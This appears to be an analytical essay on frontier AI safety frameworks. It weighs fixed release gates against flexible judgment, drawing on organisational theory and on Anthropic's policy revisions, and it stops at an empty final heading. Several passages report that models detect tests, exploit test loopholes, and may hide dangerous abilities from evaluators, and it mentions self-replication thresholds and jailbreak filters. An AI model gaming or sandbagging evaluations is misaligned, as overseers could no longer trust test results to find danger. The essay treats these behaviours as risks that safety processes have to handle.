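# Fixed Gates or Flexible Judgment: Fitting AI Safety Processes to the Pace of Capability Change

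## Safety frameworks and the theory of organizational fit

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's plan for finding severe dangers in its most capable models and responding to them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organization that introduced the idea. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that lawmakers have since begun to require frameworks, in the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. Some large developers still have none, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of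 safety grades for AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

Most frameworks cover the same few dangers: models that help someone build a biological weapon, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research and so speed up everything else. Their core commitments are conditional. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the general form from Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy: if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still use such commitments to prepare for it together. But a company has to write the commitment before anyone has seen a model with capability X. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identifies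 this as a difficulty that traditional risk management does not face.

### One release decision

To judge whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a company compares the model with a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that the published thresholds for biology differ only slightly. They are all based on whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

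The first step is testing. Biologists write questions about the steps of the work and compare the model's answers with those of experts. In an uplift trial, testers measure how much the model's help improves novices' results on relevant tasks. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge and tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, since a patient user may get a correct answer to a question that the model failed in a hurried test.

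Someone then has to judge whether the results meet the threshold. OpenAI's "High" level for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. A quiz score alone can't establish that assistance is "meaningful", and evaluators may not reach a clear yes or no. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), these companies applied the heightened safeguards as a precaution.

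If the model falls clearly short of the threshold, the company releases it normally. If the model crosses it, the company can still release it under restrictions: filters that block dangerous requests, wider access for vetted users only, and tighter security to prevent theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company can also withhold the model or stop developing it. The version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarize has a tier for each case, with release under suitable protections at moderate risk, no release at high risk, and an end to development at critical risk.

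A company can settle each part of this path beforehand or leave it open until the model exists.

| Element | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Named tests under stated conditions | Experts choose tests to suit the model |
| Pass mark | A numerical score | A description, such as "meaningful assistance" |
| Safeguard | A list of required protections | Any protections that support a strong argument for safety |
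| Decider | A named officer or board with power to stop a release | Whichever executives take up the question |
| Deadline | Testing ends before release, or recurs at set intervals | Testing happens when staff see a need |
| Consequence | Release stops until the safeguards are ready | The decider weighs risks, benefits and competitors |

A fixed gate, in the full sense, is a rule that blocks training or release until a stated condition holds, and it must be firm in several respects at once. xAI, for example, bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores, which makes them very definite. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach of a threshold to a decision about release, and for that reason it called the thresholds effectively non-binding. Anthropic's policy before 2026 firmly promised a pause if the required protections were not ready, but Williams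 and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the company never clearly defined the safeguard standards for its higher tiers.

The rows also differ in how much foresight they require. To set a fixed test or list of safeguards, a company has to guess how future models will be dangerous and what will contain them. It can name the person who decides, or promise to finish testing before release, with almost no forecasting. Companies can also rewrite fixed rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more between February and July 2026. Each element of a process can therefore be more or less rigid or adaptive, and a process can be strict within one decision while its rules change considerably between decisions.

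### Burns and Stalker's electronics firms

Management researchers were debating firm and loose procedures long before AI companies existed. Contingency theory is the view that an organization performs well when its structure fits its environment, so no structure is best everywhere. *The Management of Innovation* (Burns and Stalker, 1961), an early and still influential statement of this view, examined British electronics firms that had operated in Scotland during the Second World War. The industry had grown largely through war work, and peace took away the conditions these firms knew. Poggi (2003) explains in *Tom Burns*, a memoir of the study's main author, that Burns wanted to know how each firm's way of organizing people affected its chances of surviving the change.

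Burns relied mostly on long, loosely structured interviews, which he taped and replayed many times, and on close observation of daily life in the plants, including who sat with whom in the cafeteria. He found that younger employees often held the scientific and technical knowledge their firm depended on. In most industries of the time, senior staff regarded themselves as the firm's chief resource and had the titles and pay to match. An electronics firm that rewarded people for what they knew put its senior staff on the defensive, and informal factions formed around the winners and the losers. Top managers also could not follow the technology and the market for everyone else, because too much was changing for a few people to keep up with.

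This material led to a contrast between two ways of running an organization. A mechanistic system divides the work into specialized tasks, precisely defines the rights, duties and methods of each post, and sends instructions down a hierarchy whose head supposedly knows everything that matters. In an organic system, people keep redefining their tasks as they work with one another. Information and advice travel sideways, nobody may pass a problem along as someone else's responsibility, and whoever proves best informed takes the lead in a decision.

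Burns and Stalker judged that the mechanistic form suited stable conditions and the organic form suited changing ones. A changing environment keeps producing problems that fall outside every existing job, and in a firm with strict boundaries, people pass these problems back and forth. A design engineer described what happened after designers handed their work over to production: "you get tennis games played with the responsibility for anything that goes wrong". The engineer added that faults kept arising from features the designers had not thought important.

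Burns and Stalker concluded that "there is no optimum type of management system". They saw the mechanistic and organic forms as ends of a scale with intermediate stages between them, and a single firm could use both or move from one to the other as its situation changed. They found nothing in their experience to justify replacing mechanistic management where conditions were stable. The organic form also made managers anxious about what they ought to be doing and what others were up to, and many of them longed for more definition.

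Burns and Stalker's two forms match the two columns of the table only roughly. In one of their examples of mechanistic management, the boss, not the rule book, decides how late an employee has to be to count as late. So a mechanistic firm can allow a great deal of discretion, provided that it belongs to the people at the top. A safety framework that lets the chief executive overrule the safety staff leaves the consequence open, but it is not organic in their sense, because authority stays with rank instead of moving to the people who understand the model best. Flexible judgment, in which named people weigh all the evidence case by case, can be either mechanistic or organic.

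The sociologist Gordon Marshall argued that the study's main findings still looked robust after more than a quarter of a century of further research. He also highlighted a point the book introduces only near its end, that the code of conduct imposed by the chief executive was the main influence on how a firm was run. Firms did not move into the right structure simply because their markets demanded it. However, a more recent review, *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures* (Kessler, Nixon and Nord, 2017), found that researchers had measured the two forms inconsistently, which makes their results hard to combine.

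### Kinds of change

"Changing conditions" can mean several things. In *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules*, Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009) observed that earlier studies had often mixed these meanings together, and they built a computer simulation to separate them. Three of their distinctions matter most for AI. They wrote about business opportunities, whereas a safety team deals with new models and new abilities in existing ones.

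Velocity is the rate at which new situations arrive. In early 2025, AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a human programmer less than ten minutes. A year later, Bengio and colleagues put the figure at about half an hour. Anthropic's Mythos followed in the first half of 2026 and found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. By June, the company had released a safeguarded successor to the public.

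Unpredictability means that new situations follow no pattern on which to base a rule. For example, a rule that requires extra testing whenever a training run exceeds a certain size works as long as bigger runs are what make models more capable. By early 2026, however, more and more of the improvement came from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and a rule about run size would miss those gains. Skill at one task was also a poor guide to skill at another, since systems that could answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

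Ambiguity is difficulty in understanding a situation even after it has arisen. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it recognized the test and changed its behavior.

A technology can change quickly and still be fairly predictable. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish grows at a steady rate, for example, a company can write next year's tests today. A field that hardly changes, on the other hand, may still produce results that nobody knows how to interpret.

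### From fast change to loose process

One could easily conclude from Burns and Stalker that AI companies should keep their safety processes loose because the technology changes fast. Companies reason in much the same way. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough, because AI is developing so rapidly. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends its qualitative thresholds on the grounds that they allow flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still at an early stage.

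Rapid change may not be the kind that calls for a looser organization, in which case the pace of AI progress does little to determine how it should be governed. Burns and Stalker also judged success by whether firms survived and prospered, and a firm can do both while releasing a product that harms people outside it. An organic system holds together largely through a shared interest in what they called the "survival and growth of the firm", which is an odd thing to rely on when deciding whether to withhold the firm's most valuable product.

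Views on what a company should do fall into four main groups. Supporters of fixed gates want the tests, limits and consequences in writing before the model exists, because a company that decides case by case under commercial pressure can usually find a reason to release. Supporters of flexible judgment reply that rules written for last year's models will often measure the wrong thing in this year's, so they would let informed people weigh the available evidence. Others would keep a few firm rules and leave the rest to judgment, an approach that Davis and colleagues call simple rules. The last group would slow AI development until careful testing and review can keep up, rather than change the process.

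## The case for fixed gates

Supporters of fixed gates distrust decisions that a company makes late in a model's development. By the time a test suggests that the model is dangerous, the company has paid for the training, told customers what is coming and watched its competitors catch up. Executives who a year earlier would have sincerely promised to stop now have strong reasons to continue. If they published the stopping point in advance, releasing the model at least requires them to break a public promise.

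### A promise that becomes costly to keep

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave this worry its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They compared a government that follows a rule with one that uses discretion, choosing whatever is best in the current situation. They found that discretion can give worse results even when the government has the right goals and correctly foresees the effects of its actions. This happens because people base their decisions today partly on what they expect the government to do later.

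One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. If people were sure the government would never build the levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will, so they build houses there, and the government then sensibly pays to protect them. Everyone has acted reasonably, and the result is still worse than if a law had banned the houses.

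An AI company can face the same problem. Suppose its next model is worth 100 if it comes out on time, and there is an even chance that tests will find a dangerous ability. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes expected harm of 60, which this company counts in full as its own loss. Pausing until safeguards are ready costs 80 in lost business. Building the safeguards early costs only 10 and lets the model go out on time whatever the tests find. But the staff have other priorities, and they will build the safeguards early only if they believe the company would really pause.

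| What staff expect after a bad result | Safeguards built early | Value if tests find no danger | Value if tests find danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company will weigh its options | No | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| The company will pause | Yes | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Before the test, the promise to pause is clearly the better policy. But if the test finds danger and nobody has built the safeguards, release is worth 40 and a pause is worth 20, so a company that weighs its options will release. Its staff can predict this, so they have no reason to believe the promise or build the safeguards, and the value to the company returns to 70.

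Nobody in this example is greedy or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott say the same of their policymakers, who do consider the whole future. But nothing makes those policymakers account for how people's expectations of their later choice affect what people do earlier. A real company is more tempted to release than this one, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. If it counted only 10 of the 60 as its own loss, release would be worth 90 after the bad result, compared with 20 for a pause.

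The promise's value depends on whether staff can build the safeguards. If the early work fails, the gate forces a real pause. With these numbers, the promise remains the better policy as long as the work succeeds more than half the time, but it is worth only 50 if the work always fails.

The effect of the promise also depends on who is supposed to react to it. During the argument over Anthropic's 2026 revision, one defender of the original policy compared it to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after the first missiles have landed achieves nothing, but a believable threat to retaliate may stop anyone from launching them. Similarly, a believable promise to pause might have made a race between AI companies less likely, even if pausing in the middle of a race does little good. This is harder to accept than the point about staff, because a competitor that expects Anthropic to pause may see a chance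 to overtake it.

### Unclear results and interested readers

Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even if everyone reads the facts correctly. But safety tests often leave room for doubt, and the people who interpret the results usually want to release the model. They may decide that the novices in a trial improved, but not "meaningfully", or that a worrying score came from an unrealistic test. Each judgment can be defensible even if all of them favor release. The usual cautionary example is the managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If the company sets the pass mark before the model exists, there is less to argue about.

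Anthropic's first policy had something close to such a mark. A model would reach the next safety level if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help, each taking an expert two to eight hours. The October 2024 version turned this ability into a checkpoint that called for more testing. It also added a threshold for a model that could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Applying that threshold takes more judgment than counting completed tasks, because someone has to decide what an entry-level researcher's work consists of and how much of it the model can do.

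Even the first version left more room for interpretation than it appeared to, because the text around its numbers was vague. It described its listed tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change, and readers later disagreed about whether a score of 50% was the threshold itself or only an early warning.

A gate can also make the bias worse. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's complaint that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious problem for any gate that the company interprets. Supporters can reply that the same commercial interest affects flexible decisions, where it can influence every part of the judgment, but this helps their case only if the gate's test leaves little to interpret or someone without a stake in the release interprets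 it.

Fixed lines also help when evidence builds up slowly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Chris Painter of METR, who warns that giving up yes-or-no thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises a little with each model and no single moment sets off an alarm. If each new model is only slightly more worrying than the last, a committee that compares the two may approve every release.

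### What an outsider can check

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to do. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing. An outsider can't predict from such phrases what a company will do, or show afterwards that it broke its word.

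One version of Google DeepMind's framework described a threshold for AI research as substantially speeding up progress compared with 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling as an example. With good data, an outsider could use that wording to argue that progress had doubled and that the company should therefore act. The next version refers only to "historical rates", which makes that argument much harder to support.

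A definite limit also makes any change to it obvious. If the standard exists only in the judgment of a few executives, it can weaken without anyone changing a document. Stelling and colleagues make this point about risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company will accept. A company that never states its tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it.

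California's SB-53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law has little to enforce if a framework leaves every important decision to the company. It may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since they could be fined for breaking specific commitments.

An Anthropic researcher proposed a test of whether a policy is firm enough, known as the LeCun test after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would keep another company safe, or at least make its failures easy to see, even if that company put someone who dismisses the danger in charge of the policy. Flexible judgment does badly on this test because its results depend so heavily on who makes the decisions.

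Stelling and colleagues are more cautious than most supporters of gates. They accept that discretion may suit a framework meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks, but they object to treating the same document as a way to hold the company to account.

### Preparing for a known gate

In the numerical example, the gate worked by motivating staff to build safeguards before anyone tested the model. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Its policy required strong protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, for models that might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Researchers developed new filters largely because of that requirement.

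Engineers also had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap enough to run at scale. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided which customers deserved exemptions, and made sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same protections. Many of these people had more urgent work. A written requirement gave them a common goal and gave one executive a reason to keep asking about it. Karnofsky, who later argued for dropping the pause commitment, believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy.

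That is a notable concession, though it comes from inside the company and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It also concerns a goal that Anthropic could reach. Protecting a model from theft by a determined government is much harder, and a gate that required it might simply have stopped the company.

Anthropic's 2026 policy replaces the old pressure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic accepts that missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on it, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Zvi doubts this will be enough. He thinks public goals make a company more likely to act, but are weak protection if it would rather not.

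### When it pays to write the rule first

Legal scholars have a similar debate about laws. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterward what was excessive.

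Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to investigate the problem and settle the answer in advance. Standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what a court will decide and each court has to work it out afresh. If a rule takes C more work to write and saves s each time someone applies it, it saves work overall once the number of uses, n, is large enough that n × s is greater than C. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often and in much the same form. If cases are rare or very different from one another, lawmakers will spend a lot of effort on answers that nobody needs.

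Security engineers, product teams, outside testers and regulators all have to act on a threshold, and all of them save effort if they know what it means. This supports fixed gates even though frontier models look like a poor fit for them. Each company releases only a few major models a year, and those models differ in ways that matter for safety. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A company that learns what "adequate safeguards" means only after training a model can't build them during training.

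The answer probably differs from one danger to another. Companies ask whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon every time they release a major model, and their published thresholds are already very similar, so the effort of working out a good rule would be spread over many decisions. A company may cross the threshold for automating its own research only once, with a model unlike any before it. Kaplow's test gives much less reason to settle the details in advance in that case, although the argument about temptation still applies and may be strongest there.

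### What critics said about the 2024 and 2026 revisions

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, staff had to write a report arguing that a new model was still far enough below the threshold. They sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, who would together make what the policy called "the ultimate determination". One critic complained that staff would now design the tests as they went along, and that a chief executive with a huge incentive to release would have the final say. The critic also asked why the company needed more flexibility after a year of experience, when it presumably knew more about the risks.

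Part of this complaint was wrong. The 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, as another reader pointed out, and the chief executive could not declare a model safe until staff had made the case that it was. The critic withdrew both points but kept the main one, that the first policy had at least aimed for a trigger based on a test result, while the second relied on an internal company process that outsiders could barely see.

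The consequences had also become less strict. Under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic found that a released model was more dangerous than its tests had shown, it would stop offering the model to new customers. The 2024 version let the company use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, but it did not explain what would happen if the full safeguards proved impossible to build.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, who came to view the revision fairly favorably, still give one of the best arguments against it. The old promise discouraged Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model, because doing so would have visibly broken the company's word and might have drawn in regulators. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which regularly assess the danger from all its models. If it judged the risk unacceptable in a report and defended the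 release anyway, that would be unlikely to cause the same alarm. Williams and Freund were less worried than others because they had never thought a pause likely, and because an escape clause had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

However, the revision also changed what happens if companies fail to agree. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if others lagged behind. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Without coordination, the default is now continued development rather than caution, and Anthropic no longer has to use the lack of agreement as an excuse.

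Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that a careful company that pauses alone will hand the lead to careless ones. Critics answered that a company is careful only if it acts carefully, and that one keeping pace with its most reckless competitor no longer does. Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem, but they list promises Anthropic could have made anyway, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of capability. These promises would put it at little disadvantage even if no other company copied them, so competition can't explain why the new policy leaves them out.

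Others objected mainly to the broken promise. Zvi quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances become unfavorable. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that Anthropic's staff had used the policy to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that many staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be.

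Yet according to Zvi, hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, one of the harshest critics, called the old policy unworkable and agreed that the company should abandon it, but insisted that it answer for the broken promise. As we would expect from Kydland and Prescott's argument, once the promise was about to force a pause, even people who had valued the promise judged the pause on its merits and decided against it.

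This is a problem for anyone who hopes that companies will bind themselves. Staff and competitors have little reason to believe in a gate that a company can remove when it becomes inconvenient, and the gate will hold only if someone outside the company enforces it. Williams and Freund draw a similar conclusion from Anthropic's own reasoning, arguing that if the company can't act safely alone, it should push harder for regulation that covers everyone.

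### A gate that blocks the wrong thing

Even a gate that nobody can remove may be set in the wrong place. Thomas thinks the early commitments failed partly because it was extremely hard to choose sensible, precise thresholds years ahead. In a small example from Anthropic's first year under its policy, the company finished one set of tests three days late. It said it had used the time to improve the tests, so meeting the deadline would have produced a worse result.

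Supporters reply that a rule can respond to new information. Kydland and Prescott note that a policy can specify in advance how a decision will depend on what people later observe. A gate can likewise require strong security if a model can carry out cyberattacks on its own, and ordinary security if it can't.

A gate can also fix the aim and leave the method open. Anthropic's 2024 revision dropped much of its earlier list of security measures, which annoyed some critics. But it stated more exactly which attackers the company had to keep out, including criminal gangs and terrorist groups, and which it did not, such as government hackers who specifically target Anthropic. One critic first called the new standard too vague, but later decided that a fixed list would have wasted effort because nobody yet knew which measures would work best. He still wanted outside auditors to check the result.

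A badly written gate may delay a harmless model for some months until the company corrects the rule, but a badly judged release could help someone start an epidemic, which nobody can reverse. Stelling and colleagues argue for safety margins and for choosing safeguards in advance, partly because some of these harms may be irreversible, so companies couldn't learn from accidents as other industries have. They also want companies to publish their reasons whenever they change a framework, so that outsiders can tell whether the company has learned something or merely lowered its standards. The timing of a change also matters, and Zvi credits Anthropic for announcing its retreat openly instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

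These replies work best for the parts of a gate that need little forecasting, such as a promise to keep a model in-house until the company has shown that thieves can't steal it. A fixed test score is riskier because a model might recognize the test and hide its ability. The gate would then let through the kind of model it was meant to stop, and staff could cite the passing score in answer to any objections.

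## The case for flexible judgment

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea that AI companies should publish conditional safety commitments. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic full time, mainly to work on its own set of such commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a month later he began pressing for a rewrite. Version 3.0 came out in February 2026 without the promise to pause, and he published a long defense of the new policy. He is hardly neutral, since he works for the company and, as one critic pointed out, his family stands to become very rich from it. But much of his case comes from watching staff try to carry out the old policy.

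Karnofsky thinks a safety policy should reduce risk as much as it can for each unit of cost to the business, because he expects people to evade or abandon demands that cost a lot and achieve little. He says his reason is not that he values profits for their own sake.

### What the author of a rule has to foresee

A rigid commitment helps prevent later mistakes if its author correctly predicted what the right action would be, but if the prediction was wrong, it makes the right action harder to take. The people who care most about safety often do the work that a safety policy creates, so a misjudged requirement pulls them away from more important problems. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. Eventually, people may resent safety policies in general.

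Karnofsky's argument is that a bad rule can reduce safety as well as delay releases. This makes the comparison that supporters of gates often draw, between releasing a harmless model late and releasing a dangerous one, less one-sided.

Anthropic wrongly expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold. In biology, it spent months unable to show that the risk was either low or high. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone and expects companies to spend a long time in it. AI research raised a similar problem. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

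One critic complained that Anthropic had written ambiguous criteria, dismissed warnings about them, and then acted surprised when the results were ambiguous. Another reader asked whether anyone had proposed clearer criteria at the time that still looked good in hindsight. The critic offered none, and answered that finding them was the job of the people building the technology, who shouldn't build it if they couldn't find any. That may be a good argument for slowing down, but it does little to show that a company could have written better gates in 2023.

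A company is free to correct a bad rule, as supporters of gates can also point out, but Karnofsky found that correcting one took a year, partly because so many people saw any loosening as dishonorable. He would like it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, and easier to change policies that don't work. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of change a company is making. Making promises hard to change helps people believe them, but it also keeps mistaken ones in force.

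### Jailbreaks and security

Karnofsky counts protection against jailbreaks as a success for the old policy, though he is unsure that the goal deserved so much effort. He was also impressed by how publishing a report discouraged careless decisions without forbidding them. The report explained why Anthropic believed its protections met the standard, and when staff later considered weakening a filter or exempting a customer, someone would often point out that they'd have to explain the change in the next update.

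Karnofsky gives security a mixed verdict. The policy required Anthropic to meet ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, and the company did a lot of hiring and building to get there. Much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make it hard to steal the enormous file of model weights. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

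Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even a skilled employee with authorized access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders, in which case Anthropic probably met it without the data limits. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only those working for a state. The amendment may have clarified a muddled rule or lowered the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it, and outsiders had no good way to tell which.

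### When a finding costs too much

The old policy's higher levels were much more demanding. People generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such defenses that quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting products so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

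This put the people assessing the models in an awkward position. Saying that a model had crossed the line could do the company enormous damage and, in Karnofsky's view, would bring the public little benefit, because competitors would carry on. He felt strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made an unreasonable call, so his account is evidence that the pressure existed but not that it distorted the result.

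A small calculation shows how the pressure could work. Suppose that ignoring a dangerous model would cause harm H, that acting on the danger would prevent the harm at a cost C, and that staff put the probability of danger at p. If they weigh the harm against the cost when deciding what to declare, they will declare the threshold crossed only when p × H is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/H. Suppose H is 100. If a declaration means installing filters at a cost of 10, staff will make it once they think danger is more than 10% likely. If it means a pause that costs 80, they will make it only once they are more than 80% sure. Staff who put the probability at 60% would therefore declare the threshold crossed in the first case but not in the second, on the same evidence. In the second case, an outsider told only that the threshold had not been crossed would not learn that staff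 thought danger was 60% likely.

Karnofsky's remedy is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic's staff only have to describe how much risk there is. An unwelcome finding doesn't automatically trigger a pause, which he expects will make it easier to be honest.

Events in November 2026 offer a partial test. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 replaced Anthropic's earlier thresholds for AI research with a single one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company had previously used this threshold to define its highest level, and it was one of the two that Karnofsky had feared would force a pause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 stock market filing in which Anthropic declared that it had met the current version of the threshold. The company had not observed a doubling with its current models and based the declaration on the progress it expected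 from future ones. It thus made an unwelcome finding early, on uncertain evidence, when the finding did not require a pause.

Karnofsky would predict that, but there are other explanations: the evidence of acceleration had grown stronger over the year, and a company about to go public has legal reasons to mention its risks. Mild consequences had not settled the matter in August either, when Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report and thought the public version understated the acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations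 leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

Separating the finding from the penalty also solves only part of the problem. Executives still have to decide whether to release the model, and they still lose 80 if they pause. They can now honestly report a 60% chance of danger and release the model anyway. Outsiders know more than they would under a gate that produced a false "no", but they are safer only if someone can act on the information.

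### Goals that staff can reach

Karnofsky concluded that a public goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the jailbreak goal was. Depending on who read it, the ASL-3 security standard was either achievable but rather easy or ambitious but unrealistic. The higher levels were so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or keep making ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline never came. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record.

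He traces the trouble to using one policy to describe what would make AI safe everywhere, assess Anthropic's own risks and motivate its staff. As a result, Anthropic had to carry out a standard meant for the whole industry, whether or not it could. Version 3.0 puts the first purpose into recommendations for all developers, the second into the Risk Reports and the third into the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

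The Roadmap's early results are encouraging but modest. By April 2, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had completed two goals by launching a set of long-shot research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither goal was very ambitious, since launching a research project is much easier than getting results from it.

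A later, harder goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to at least match the combined efforts of all participants in the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic set a target of January 2027 and expressed only moderate confidence. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. So staff can solve a research problem on time without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

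A company may do all it can in a year and still fall well short of making its models safe. The old policy at least tried to start from what safety would require. Karnofsky accepts losing that starting point because he never believed that voluntary policies could keep the risk very low on their own.

### Change or competition

The jailbreak work resembled what Burns and Stalker called an organic system, since people from many departments shared a problem that belonged to none of them and kept adjusting the filters as the products changed. Under contingency theory, such a system suits work whose tasks nobody can specify in advance.

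Only part of Karnofsky's case depends on AI progress being fast and irregular. He also argues that a company that pauses alone mainly helps its competitors. That would be true even in a slow-moving industry, but it would not apply if every company faced the same rule.

| Karnofsky's claim | If progress were slow and regular | If every company faced the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee the right tests and safeguards | Much weaker | Unchanged |
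| Nobody can build defenses against state hackers in time | Weaker, as there would be more time to build them | Weaker, as everyone could wait for them |
| A company that pauses alone mainly helps its competitors | Unchanged | No longer applies |
| Severe consequences distort findings | Still true wherever tests are unclear | Weaker, as a pause would cost less |

Contingency theory supports the first claim but is little help with the third. Even the first claim depends more on unpredictability and ambiguity than on speed.

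The argument from competition also depends on current politics. Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped today would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He adds that whoever is leading a race can most credibly propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has described some in a private document. But they depend on factors such as the political climate and who would find the evidence convincing, and he doesn't trust himself to turn them into a rule.

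If competition is the obstacle, the natural remedy is a law that binds everyone, and such a law can contain gates. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the problem to the companies. He would recommend that governments adopt a system like the regulation of medicines, where a developer has to show that the risk is low but can choose how to show it. He would therefore keep the method flexible even if competition disappeared. The missing pause is a separate matter, because someone could accept his view of tests and safeguards and still want a regulator with the power to stop a release.

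### GovAI's assessment

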